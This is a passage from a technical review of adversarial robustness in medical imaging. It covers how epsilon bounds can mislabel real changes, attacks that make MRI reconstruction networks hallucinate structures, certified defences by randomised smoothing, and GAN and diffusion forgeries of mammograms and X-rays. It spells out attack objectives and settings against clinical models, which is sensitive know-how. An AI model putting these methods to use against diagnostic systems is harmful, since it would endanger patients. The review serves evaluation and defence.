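The researchers then tested whether models also gave the changed digits their new labels. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label to 33% of the digits that people had relabelled, while a network trained against PGD at the same ε gave it to none. The comparison uses a few dozen digits at most, but other defended models also did worse than the undefended one.

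One of the models was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of test digits under any perturbation within ε = 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program at that ε, it kept the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps its answer even on altered images where the answer should change.

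These values of ε are about ten times the usual 8/255, so the percentages do not apply to scans. The effect of ε depends on its size relative to the contrast of the feature. A pen stroke in these digits has a contrast of nearly 1, so an ε of 0.4 is less than half the stroke's contrast. In the CT example, ε is two and a half times the lesion's contrast.

### How a model learns to ignore a real change

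A model that ignores real changes can still be accurate on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task in which one feature, with values of −0.5 and +0.5, determines the true label. A second feature, with values of −1 and +1, is almost unrelated to the label in the wider world but nearly always matches it in the dataset. A perturbation of just over 0.5 can reverse the first feature, while reversing the second takes more than 1. If developers train for robustness at ε = 0.99, the model does best by ignoring the first feature and relying only on the second, and it then scores well on both ordinary and attacked test images.

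Adversarial training on CT could also teach a model to ignore faint lesions. With an ε of 12.5 HU, the ball around a healthy scan contains versions with a lesion 5 HU darker than the surrounding tissue, and training treats all of them as healthy. Neither paper tested medical images, so how often this happens in practice is unknown.

### Does a smaller epsilon avoid the problem?

The test is fair if ε is smaller than the smallest change that alters the correct label, because the original label is then correct for every image in the ball. For the example lesion, ε would have to stay below about 2.5 HU.

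The right limit on epsilon depends on the finding, however. Under the Rose criterion, the faintest detectable contrast is 5 times the noise divided by √N, where N is the number of pixels the lesion covers, so larger lesions are detectable at lower contrast. With noise of 10 HU, the threshold is 2.5 HU for 400 pixels, 1.25 HU for 1,600 and 0.5 HU for 10,000. Real readers probably do not combine thousands of pixels this well, and correlated noise makes detection harder, so the true limits for large lesions should be higher than these figures.

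Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, and concluded that a single radius for all the data may be hard to justify. A tester could instead give each pixel its own limit, εᵢ, and projection would still clip each pixel separately. For example, a CT test might allow 12 HU in bone and 1 HU in brain tissue. The limit has to be small wherever a faint lesion could appear, not just around existing lesions, because an attack can also add one.

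A smaller ε also leaves larger harmless changes untested, such as brightening the whole scan by 5 HU, and a model may fail on those. A better measure of distance would have to place each image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because a program could use it to classify any new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

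A model trained with a small ε can still ignore real changes. In the digit experiments, even networks trained with an ε below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on the relabelled images, which lay well outside the ball used in training. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

### What PGD finds in the ball

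PGD will not necessarily find the scan without the lesion, even though the ball contains one. PGD raises the model's loss, and in an ordinary model a noise-like pattern of many small changes usually does this fastest. Such a pattern hardly affects the lesion's average brightness. If each of the 400 lesion pixels changes by 12.5 HU, up or down at random, the average typically shifts by about 0.6 HU, whereas erasing the lesion requires a shift of 5 HU.

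Adversarial training changes the gradients that PGD follows. Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate how well maps of these gradients pointed to the disease, from 0 (useless) to 5 (clear and unambiguous). Each radiologist rated 100 images per type of scan.

| Training | X-ray | MRI | CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial | 2.20 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| Adversarial, dual batch normalization | 2.69 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

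The maps from ordinary models looked almost like noise. Those from adversarially trained models pointed to the disease more often, but even the best averaged only about the middle of the scale. An attack that follows these maps should place more of its changes on the disease, but radiologists did not diagnose attacked images in the study.

Experiments with everyday photographs have tested whether perturbations change what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people perturbed photographs for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network had little effect. Those computed on an adversarially trained network, at an L2 norm of 30, led people to give answers that didn't match the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at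 a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 30 is about two and a half times the largest L2 norm that an L-infinity ε of 8/255 allows in an image of that size.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that changes within the usual ε of 8/255 can leave an image that no longer fits its label. They used AutoAttack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to attack a model trained to be unusually robust, and fooled it on 2,629. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those images. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people made the same wrong choice. The rest showed no clear object.

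If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be about 90%, so a model that saw exactly as people do would also fall short of 100%. But the readers belonged to the research team, and they made mistakes on the unaltered versions too, though their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked ones. The photographs are also tiny, which makes an object easier to obscure.

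The same kind of search can strengthen diagnostic features. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used projected gradient steps on adversarially trained models to make medical images easier to learn from. The steps raised the score of the correct label while limiting the L2 norm of the change to 8, an average of about 5 grey levels in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Melanomas appeared to gain more irregular borders and more colours. In a trial run with a larger limit, harmless moles tended to turn into smooth, uniform blobs. Beginners who trained on enhanced skin images later classified 45% of unaltered ones correctly, against 38% for a control group and 25% by chance. The benefit largely disappeared when the enhanced images came in random order instead of with the most strongly enhanced first.

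A search in the opposite direction might weaken those features, but the study did not test this on doctors. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* argues more generally that small perturbations can carry meaning. Its example is a line drawing laid over a photograph. The drawing changes few pixels, but people can read it, so a model that sees as people do should respond to it.

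### Relabelling attacked medical images

In the test by Foote and colleagues, the model missed the tumour in all 20 attacked patches. The pathologist found tumour in those patches about as often as in the originals, so the model's errors did not come from a general loss of the visible evidence.

The result is weak evidence about other findings or other models. The test included no healthy patches, so it could not show whether an attack can make healthy tissue look cancerous. Even if the attack had changed none of the 20 diagnoses, the true rate of changed diagnoses could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The model was a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, and attacks on such models are the most likely to produce noise-like perturbations. Tumour cells in stained tissue also have distinct shapes and colours, which are probably harder to erase than a faint shadow on CT.

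In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a segmentation program to outline the lesion and change only the pixels inside it, within a fixed bound. They try to preserve the lesion's texture and use SSIM to judge how well the change is hidden. A high SSIM score does not establish that a doctor would still make the same diagnosis. Because the changes fall on the pixels that show the disease, the assumption that the label stays correct needs checking more than it does for an attack on the background.

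### Three ways to harm a patient

A perturbation inside the ball can change the model's output and mislead the clinician. For example, the model may miss a stroke that is still visible in the scan. A radiologist who reads the scan independently can correct the error, so the harm depends on how much the hospital relies on the model.

The altered image can also mislead the clinician. If an attacker erases the signs of a stroke from a scan, a model's report of no stroke matches the altered scan but is wrong about the patient. A robustness test that keeps the original label counts this as the model's error, but no training can restore evidence that is no longer in the pixels. The hospital would have to detect the tampering or use other evidence, such as a second scan.

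Finally, visible noise can make a finding harder to see without erasing it. Suppose an attack randomly adds or subtracts 12.5 HU at every pixel of an image that already has 10 HU of noise. The combined noise is √(10² + 12.5²), or about 16 HU. The signal-to-noise ratio of the 5 HU lesion falls from 10 to about 6, which is still above the threshold of 5. For a lesion of the same size with the average contrast of penumbra, 2.6 HU, the ratio falls from 5.2 to 3.2, and a reader would probably miss it.

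To separate these harms, researchers need doctors to read the scans without seeing the model's answer. If doctors miss more findings on attacked scans than on the originals, the image itself has become misleading or harder to read. A third set of scans, with the same perturbation shuffled at random separately within the lesion and within the rest of the image, can help researchers tell which. Shuffling destroys the finer pattern but keeps the average change in the lesion, so a lesion that the attack has uniformly brightened stays brightened. Researchers therefore also have to measure that average change and compare it with the lesion's original contrast.

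## Does a small change in scanner data stay small after reconstruction?

An MRI or CT scanner records raw measurements, which software reconstructs into the image that a radiologist reads. If an attacker alters the measurements, the attack's projection step can keep them within ε of the originals, but it does not directly limit the change in the image. How much the image can change depends on the reconstruction method as well as on ε.

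### From measurements to a picture

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image. The grid of these values is k-space. Its centre describes coarse shapes and holds large values, while its edges describe fine detail and hold small ones. A CT scanner measures projections, the attenuation of X-rays along lines through the body from many angles. One equation covers both:

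$$y = Ax + e$$

Here x is the true image, A describes the physics of the scanner, e is noise and y is the list of measurements.

A complete MRI scan is slow, so scanners often skip part of k-space. At fourfold acceleration they measure about a quarter of it. Many images may then fit the measurements almost equally well, and the software must choose one. Zero-filling, the simplest method, sets the missing values to zero and adds up the waves. Classical methods look for an image that fits the measurements and has a simple structure. Total variation minimisation, for example, favours images with few changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels.

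Neural networks learn from complete scans what the missing data usually add to the image. A U-Net cleans up the zero-filled image, while VarNet alternates this clean-up with steps that make the image fit the measurements better. Most of the studies below use fastMRI, a set of raw knee and brain scans. *fastMRI* (2018) introduced the dataset and described it as the largest public set of raw MRI data at the time.

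### The Lipschitz constant

A reconstruction method F has Lipschitz constant L if, for all measurements y and all perturbations δ,

$$\|F(y+\delta)-F(y)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

A perturbation of norm at most ε then moves the picture by at most Lε.

For a complete scan, a Fourier transform scaled to preserve lengths has L = 1, but only in the L2 norm. Each pixel is a weighted sum of all k-space values, so if all 320 × 320 values change by ε, a single pixel can change by 320ε.

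Skipping measurements can raise L even without a neural network. Suppose the skipped lines fold the image so that two pixels, a and b, overlap, and two receiver coils in different positions record a + 0.9b and 0.9a + b. If the first measurement rises by ε and the second falls by ε, the computed value of a rises by 10ε and that of b falls by 10ε. If both measurements rise by ε, each computed value rises by only about 0.5ε. L is 10 here, but only opposite, equal changes in the two measurements are amplified that much. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned.

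For a network, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers gives an upper limit on L. If each of twenty layers at most doubles a change, the limit is about a million, which is correct but too large to be useful. Attacks give a lower limit, because L is at least the ratio of output change to input change for any perturbation.

*Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* (Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya, 2025) proves a bound for networks that alternate clean-up with a data-consistency step. At the frequencies the scanner measured, the output changes by at most a constant times the size of the perturbation. The constant depends partly on the network's Lipschitz constant. The bound does not cover the frequencies the scanner skipped, where most of the damage appears.

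### An attack that draws a line

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to make networks draw something that was not in the scan. They attacked pretrained U-Net and VarNet models on fastMRI knee and brain data. Their target image, t, was the network's own clean reconstruction with a short white line added in the centre. With z for the k-space data and m for a mask that is 1 around the line and 0 elsewhere, the attack solves

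$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \frac{\|m\odot(F(z+\delta)-t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1}+\frac{\|(1-m)\odot(F(z+\delta)-F(z))\|_2^2}{\|1-m\|_1} .$$

The first term rewards drawing the line, and the second penalises changes elsewhere. The attack took 150 sign steps of α = 10⁻⁷ from a random start, clipped every change to ε = 10⁻⁶ and kept the best perturbation. It altered only the real parts of the complex k-space values.

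The table compares clean and attacked scans, first after zero-filling and then after the network. NRMSE, the normalised root-mean-square error, measures the difference relative to the original.

| Model and data | NRMSE, zero-filled | NRMSE, network | SSIM, zero-filled | SSIM, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
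| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The U-Net brain reconstructions changed far more than their inputs did, while VarNet's changed much less. Results also varied widely between scans. For U-Net on brains, the standard deviation of the NRMSE was 1.07, larger than the average. On multi-coil knees, which model was affected more depends on which of the two scores is used.

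A short line should barely affect a score for the whole image, so an SSIM of 0.68 means the attack changed much more than it was meant to. Buğday and colleagues saw false grooves in brain images and altered joint structure in knee images, well outside the target area. They identified these artefacts without a radiologist and did not count how many reconstructions contained a visible line.

They also took the final value of the objective, about 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success, but fastMRI pixel values are so small that an error as large as the image itself would give a similar value. If a change of at most 10⁻⁶ per value produces an NRMSE of 0.01, typical pixel values are around 10⁻⁴, and their squares are around 10⁻⁸.

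### How small is a millionth in k-space?

An ε of 10⁻⁶ can't be compared directly with the usual 8/255, which is about 30,000 times larger, because the two are on different scales. The 1% to 2% change in the zero-filled images is the more useful figure. *MRBench* (2026) notes that the numerical scale of MRI measurements varies between datasets and processing pipelines, and it tests models on data multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. Multiplying a scan by 100 makes the same ε a hundred times smaller relative to the data.

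The perturbation can also be compared with scanner noise. *Inference Stage Denoising for Undersampled MRI Reconstruction* (2024) gives a noise standard deviation of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for single-coil fastMRI knee slices that contain no anatomy. A length-preserving Fourier transform leaves the noise per value unchanged, so ε is about a tenth of the noise. For multi-coil scans, *Robust multi-coil MRI reconstruction via self-supervised denoising* (2024) reports signal-to-noise ratios of 32 dB for brains and 24 dB for knees, which put the noise at about 2.5% and 6% of a bright reference level. The perturbation therefore seems smaller than the noise already in the data.

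A single ε for all of k-space is still an odd limit, because it is negligible compared with the signal at the centre and may exceed the signal at the edges. For this reason, *Instabilities in Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction with Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues) attacks the zero-filled image rather than using an L-infinity limit in k-space. Other researchers use an L2 limit, set as a percentage of the data's norm.

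The pseudocode of the line attack has another error: it clips the real part of the altered k-space to between 0 and 1. Many k-space values are negative, so this clipping could break the epsilon bound by a wide margin, as it can for normalized images. The near-perfect zero-filled scores suggest that the final scans were not clipped this way. If the search clipped its candidates, it was testing the wrong inputs and may have missed stronger perturbations.

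### Why quality scores missed the artefacts

The scores in the table require a clean copy of the scan, which a hospital would not have. Buğday and colleagues therefore tested whether a classical reconstruction could replace the clean copy. They compared each network image with a total variation image computed from the same data, expecting the two to differ more when the scan had been attacked. The PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM values for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely.

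This is probably because the two methods' images always differ somewhat in blur, texture and leftover noise, and by amounts that vary from scan to scan, so the extra disagreement from an artefact does not stand out. Averaging over the whole image also dilutes a local change. If the perturbation puts the same artefact into both images, comparing them cannot reveal it.

Saberi and colleagues instead check whether the network's image is consistent with the measurements. They simulate a new scan of the image with different lines skipped, reconstruct an image from that scan, and compare the result with the original data. An attack mostly corrupts the frequencies that the original scan skipped. The simulated scan includes these, so the second reconstruction no longer matches. Their defence searches a small ball around the input for a correction that restores the match. It needs no retraining, and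 they report that it also worked against attackers who knew about it.

### Are networks less stable than classical methods?

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT. In its simplest form, their search maximises

$$\tfrac12\|f(y+Ar)-f(y)\|_2^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2 ,$$

where r is a change to the image before the simulated scan and λ sets the price of making it larger. Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, this search uses no ball. Barely visible changes produced severe artefacts in several networks, while classical methods handled the same changes well. Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically makes reconstruction unstable. They had computed the changes for the networks, however, so the classical methods faced only a transfer attack.

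Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked both total variation minimisation and neural networks. They ran PGD on the measurements in an L2 ball, from several random starts, and wrote out the steps of total variation minimisation so that they could compute its gradient too. On fastMRI knee images, a worst-case perturbation of 2.5% raised the average error relative to the true image from 8.4% to 13.0% for total variation, from 8.2% to 9.8% for U-Net, and from 7.1% to 9.2% for a network that repeatedly checks its image against the data.

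The rise in error relative to the true image understates how much a reconstruction changes. U-Net's error rose from 8.2% to 9.8%, but if the added error is unrelated to the original error, its reconstruction changed by about 5.5% (√(9.8² − 8.2²) ≈ 5.5). That is still far less than the 17% to 23% that Buğday and colleagues measured for U-Net on knee scans.

Training may explain part of the gap. Genzel and colleagues added random noise to their training measurements. Without it, an iterative network's error on handwritten digits rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise. They suspected that Antun and colleagues' networks had been trained without such noise, although Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP, one of the unstable networks, was trained with it. The choice of which measurements to skip also mattered. Skipping straight lines of k-space, as the fastMRI challenge does, produced visible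 artefacts in both total variation and network images.

*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) used ten knee images to compute separate perturbations for U-Net, VarNet, a classical method and a network that needs no training data. Every method was vulnerable to its own perturbations. Perturbations computed for U-Net had little effect on the classical method, and vice versa, which explains what Antun and colleagues saw. Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the methods because PGD may have come closer to the worst case for one than for another.

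| | Antun and colleagues | Genzel and colleagues | Darestani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the perturbation | penalty on its size | L2 ball | L2 ball |
| Methods attacked directly | networks | networks and total variation | all four methods |
| Main evidence | pictures | error relative to the true image | loss of image quality |

Zhang, Jia and colleagues provide evidence that the amplification is partly due to the physics. At fourfold acceleration, a one-step attack also broke classical multi-coil methods used in hospitals. At twofold acceleration, which they describe as more clinically relevant, the reconstructions from two of these methods barely changed. In a network that alternates clean-up with data consistency, passing the perturbation once through the clean-up part had little effect, while the data-consistency part produced major artefacts. This fits the folded-pixel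 example, where missing measurements cause the amplification.

A small error over the whole image can also hide damage in the areas that matter most for diagnosis. Genzel and colleagues found the central part of the knee largely unaffected, but their attack was not designed to target it. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, targeted areas that radiologists had marked as abnormal, with L2 limits of up to 2.5% per coil. In one knee with a mild ligament sprain, a 2% perturbation at eightfold acceleration made the U-Net image resemble an acute injury and the VarNet image an old tear. A senior radiologist helped interpret the images, but these are selected examples and do not show how often a diagnosis would change.

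The studies support the claim that some networks fail badly, but not the claim that classical methods are immune. A stable reconstruction also does not protect a diagnostic model that takes it as input. Genzel and colleagues made a classifier misclassify reconstructed digits that people could still read, even when the digits were reconstructed with total variation.

### Ordinary noise or only a worst case?

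Buğday and colleagues conclude that such artefacts can easily arise from noise alone, but they did not test random noise of the same size. Genzel and colleagues ran that test on simulated MRI scans of overlapping ellipses. The table gives the average error relative to the true image.

| Method | No noise | 8% random noise | 8% worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.4% | 5.5% | 20.7% |
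| U-Net | 2.9% | 3.7% | 20.4% |
| Iterative network | 1.5% | 2.5% | 19.0% |

Random noise of the same size did far less harm, and the networks coped with it better than total variation did. The number of dimensions helps explain why the noise was less harmful. Genzel and colleagues' fastMRI scans each had 17,178 complex measurements, or 34,356 real numbers. With that many dimensions, random noise typically has about 1/185 of its length along any given direction, and the chance that it has at least half is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Real networks may have many harmful directions, so random noise could cause failures more often than this suggests.

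Saberi and colleagues argue that worst cases are not rare. They cite experiments in which perturbations close to a worst-case one also caused failures, and a proof that Gaussian noise can trigger instability with non-zero probability. Neither shows that failures are common, since a non-zero probability can still be too small to matter in practice. Antun and colleagues left the question of how common failures are to large statistical tests of each network.

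Some ordinary disturbances are much simpler than noise, so a harmful one is more likely to occur by chance. Electrical spikes can corrupt a few k-space values, and Saberi and colleagues found that weak spikes can disrupt a network's reconstruction, although they used an attack to choose the spikes. Morshuis and colleagues rotated knee scans by up to 5 degrees in 0.1-degree steps and found that a considerable range of angles lowered reconstruction quality in the marked area. At −4.9 degrees, the U-Net blurred a sprained ligament enough that it could be mistaken for a tear. A patient lying slightly askew could produce such an angle without any attacker.

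## What does surviving the attack show about a clinical model?

If PGD finds an image inside the ball that the model misclassifies, and the original diagnosis still fits that image, the failure is conclusive. If PGD finds none, the search may still have missed one, so the accuracy left after an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, and neither bound covers changes outside the ball.

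### A thousand scans and three attacks

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered scans correctly. A tester then runs three attacks with the same ε and counts a scan as lost if any of them makes the model misclassify it.

| Attack | Scans it fools | Of these, new | Scans still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 (90.0%) |
| FGSM | 300 | 300 | 600 (60.0%) |
| PGD with random restarts | 420 | 125 | 475 (47.5%) |
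| Search without gradients | 250 | 20 | 455 (45.5%) |

Every row tests the same model. A tester who stopped after FGSM would report 60%, and one who averaged the three attacks would report about 58%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends counting an image as surviving only if it survives every attack, as in the table, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

The true figure may be lower still. For ImageNet models, Doldo and colleagues note that plain PGD typically gives a result within one percentage point of that from a standard set of several attacks, although some images are misclassified only after thousands of steps. The gap can be much larger for an unusual defence, as AutoAttack's results showed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* therefore presents a separate attack for each of thirteen published defences, designed by studying the defence's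 paper and source code for weak points.

The 45.5% also describes only these 1,000 scans. For new patients from the same population, sampling error adds about 3 points in either direction.

A failed attack is still better evidence of robustness than passing a random test, because an attack searches directly for disturbances that make the model fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that if a model fails on one random disturbance in a billion, a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

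### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard result for a method that works with any classifier. The method makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common label.

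Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and suppose p is above one half. The smoothed model then gives the same answer for every perturbation δ with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) .$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be to exceed a share p of a normal distribution. For p = 0.977 that number is 2, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is R = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

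Altering the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and p cannot fall far. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most. Its boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to δ, and for it the probability drops to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) .$$

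In the example, a perturbation of length 0.25 lowers p from 0.977 to 0.84 at worst, and one of length 0.5 lowers it to 0.5 at worst. No classifier that starts with the same p does worse, so the proof needs no assumption about the network.

The certificate applies to the smoothed model, not the original network. It guarantees that the answer will stay the same, but that answer may be wrong. Because the program estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The sampling also takes a lot of computing time. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies per photograph, which comes to more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for 50,000 photographs.

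Their results on ImageNet photographs show how quickly the guarantee weakens as the radius grows:

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are small for a whole image. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.0 can change only about 1,000 values by 8 grey levels each. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L-infinity attack with ε = 8/255 can reach an L2 norm of 12.2, so a certificate at radius 0.5 does not cover most of that attack's range.

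For the same model and the same ball, a proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound. Suppose a proof covered 150 of the 455 scans that survived all three attacks above. Robust accuracy would then lie between 15.0% and 45.5%, with 305 scans undecided. A hospital could compute a certificate for each new patient's scan, but without knowing the diagnosis it could not tell whether the certified answer was correct.

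The noise added in smoothing can hide faint findings. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise of σ = 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, or 100 HU in a 400 HU abdominal window. For the example lesion that is 5 HU darker than its surroundings, this noise would lower the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to about 1, well below the detection threshold. The smoothed model might then output "no lesion" with a valid certificate.

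### Certificates for medical images

In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) applied smoothing to models that outline organs and lesions, treating each pixel's label as a separate classification. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, cleaned each noisy copy of the image before the segmentation model processed it. They certified a pixel only if they could show with high confidence that it would get the same label in at least 75% of noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.67σ.

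The table gives the chest X-ray results for the best of the three networks. The Dice score measures the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| L2 radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, no certificate | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

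Laousy and colleagues attribute the collapse in the clavicle scores to the clavicles' small size. A small or faint lesion would probably fare worse, since clavicles at least contrast clearly with their surroundings. The certified scores also leave out pixels on which the model abstained because its predictions on noisy copies of the image did not agree well enough. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest certified radius allows a uniform change of only a third of a grey level across a 512 by 512 greyscale image. The noise needed to certify that radius has a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white.

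More recently, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, tried to certify calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. They tested 11 medical classification tasks at an L2 radius of 0.1. They sorted predictions into groups by confidence, and the bound for each group adds up three terms:

- the miscalibration measured on unaltered images
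- an allowance for sampling error
- the radius multiplied by the steepest slope of the confidence in that group

The result is closer to an estimate than a proof. The slope comes from the gradient at the unaltered image, and the confidence may change faster elsewhere in the ball. If the gradient were masked to zero, the model would look perfectly stable. The sampling allowance is also meant to cover the loss of accuracy under attack, but it describes chance variation between samples, whereas the perturbations in an attack are chosen deliberately. In tests with vision transformers, the bound held for 90% to 99% of the groups on eight datasets. It held less often on three datasets whose test images differed from those used to compute the bound. Fillioux and colleagues describe the work as an exploratory first step.

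### Ordinary changes outside the ball

Like slight rotations, small contrast changes can be harmless and still exceed the usual ε. Raising the contrast by 10% around mid-grey moves a pixel that is 100 levels from mid-grey by 10 levels, more than an ε of 8 allows. A model that withstands PGD may fail on such changes, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends also testing rotations, shifts and common image corruptions when a defence is meant to be general.

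*RoMIA*, a framework for training more robust chest X-ray models, cites earlier studies in which models lost accuracy on noisy X-rays, smartphone photographs of X-rays and images from a different hospital, even though none of these changes was designed to fool a model.

Watermarking, a security measure that hides a message in a scan's pixel values to prove the scan is authentic, can lower a model's accuracy. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, found that watermarks cut the accuracy of models that detect COVID-19 on CT by almost 50% at worst. Even the weakest watermark lowered the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small network, by 12.2%. A hash stored separately from the image avoids this problem.

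A PGD test that starts from typical scans does not cover patients with rare anatomy, because a small perturbation cannot turn an image of two separate kidneys into one of fused kidneys. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 vision-language models with simple questions about 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants, such as a sixth finger or fused kidneys. The models' average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare variants, while three medical students scored 91% and 83%. When the kidneys were fused, the models answered that there were two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. The best models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the newest, but size alone did not help within one model family, where accuracy on rare anatomy was 25.0% for the smallest model and 25.9% for the largest.

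### Generated tumours and generated X-rays

Image generators can alter a scan without any limit on the change to each pixel. Zhou and colleagues altered mammograms with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that a second network classifies as real. A diagnostic model misclassified the altered images in 251 of the 363 cases it had first classified correctly, or 69.1%.

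| Alteration | Correct on the real image | Fooled by the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 of 74 | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| Cancer inserted | 319 of 364 | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |

The overall figure is close to the rate for inserted cancers because they made up 319 of the 363 cases. Removing cancers worked almost every time, perhaps partly because the model already tended to classify images as cancer-free and had missed 30 of the 74 real cancers.

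Being fooled by a forged image is different from being fooled in a PGD test. The model's AUC was 0.94 when scored against what the forged images were meant to show, compared with 0.82 on the real images and their true labels. It was therefore largely classifying the forgeries as intended. Robustness training cannot fix that, just as it cannot recover a stroke erased from a CT scan.

The five breast-imaging specialists spotted 29% to 71% of the forgeries before training and 27% to 70% after it. Two readers improved significantly, and the least experienced reader got worse. They were judging only whether each image was real, so the study does not show how often they would have made the wrong diagnosis.

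*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a diffusion model redraws an X-ray, guided by a short text prompt that includes a placeholder word with no fixed meaning. The attack adjusts the prompt's internal representation to produce images that mislead the diagnostic model. It keeps the successful image closest to the original but does not impose an epsilon bound.

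The redrawn images had an average SSIM of 0.91, compared with 0.81 for images from an ordinary PGD attack. Pal and colleagues describe visible noise in the PGD images, particularly over the lungs and the centre of the chest. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the redrawn images in a test for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and for 73.8% in a test covering many diseases.

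The second figure means the clinician's reading changed for about one multi-disease image in four. Some of the model's changed answers on those images may have been reasonable. Only one clinician appears to have made the assessment, and the paper does not give the number of images. It also does not report how often the clinician's reading changed when shown the same unaltered X-ray twice, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

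### Do real attackers need small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most work on small perturbations does not address a real security problem. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and found no convincing example. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of altering it imperceptibly.

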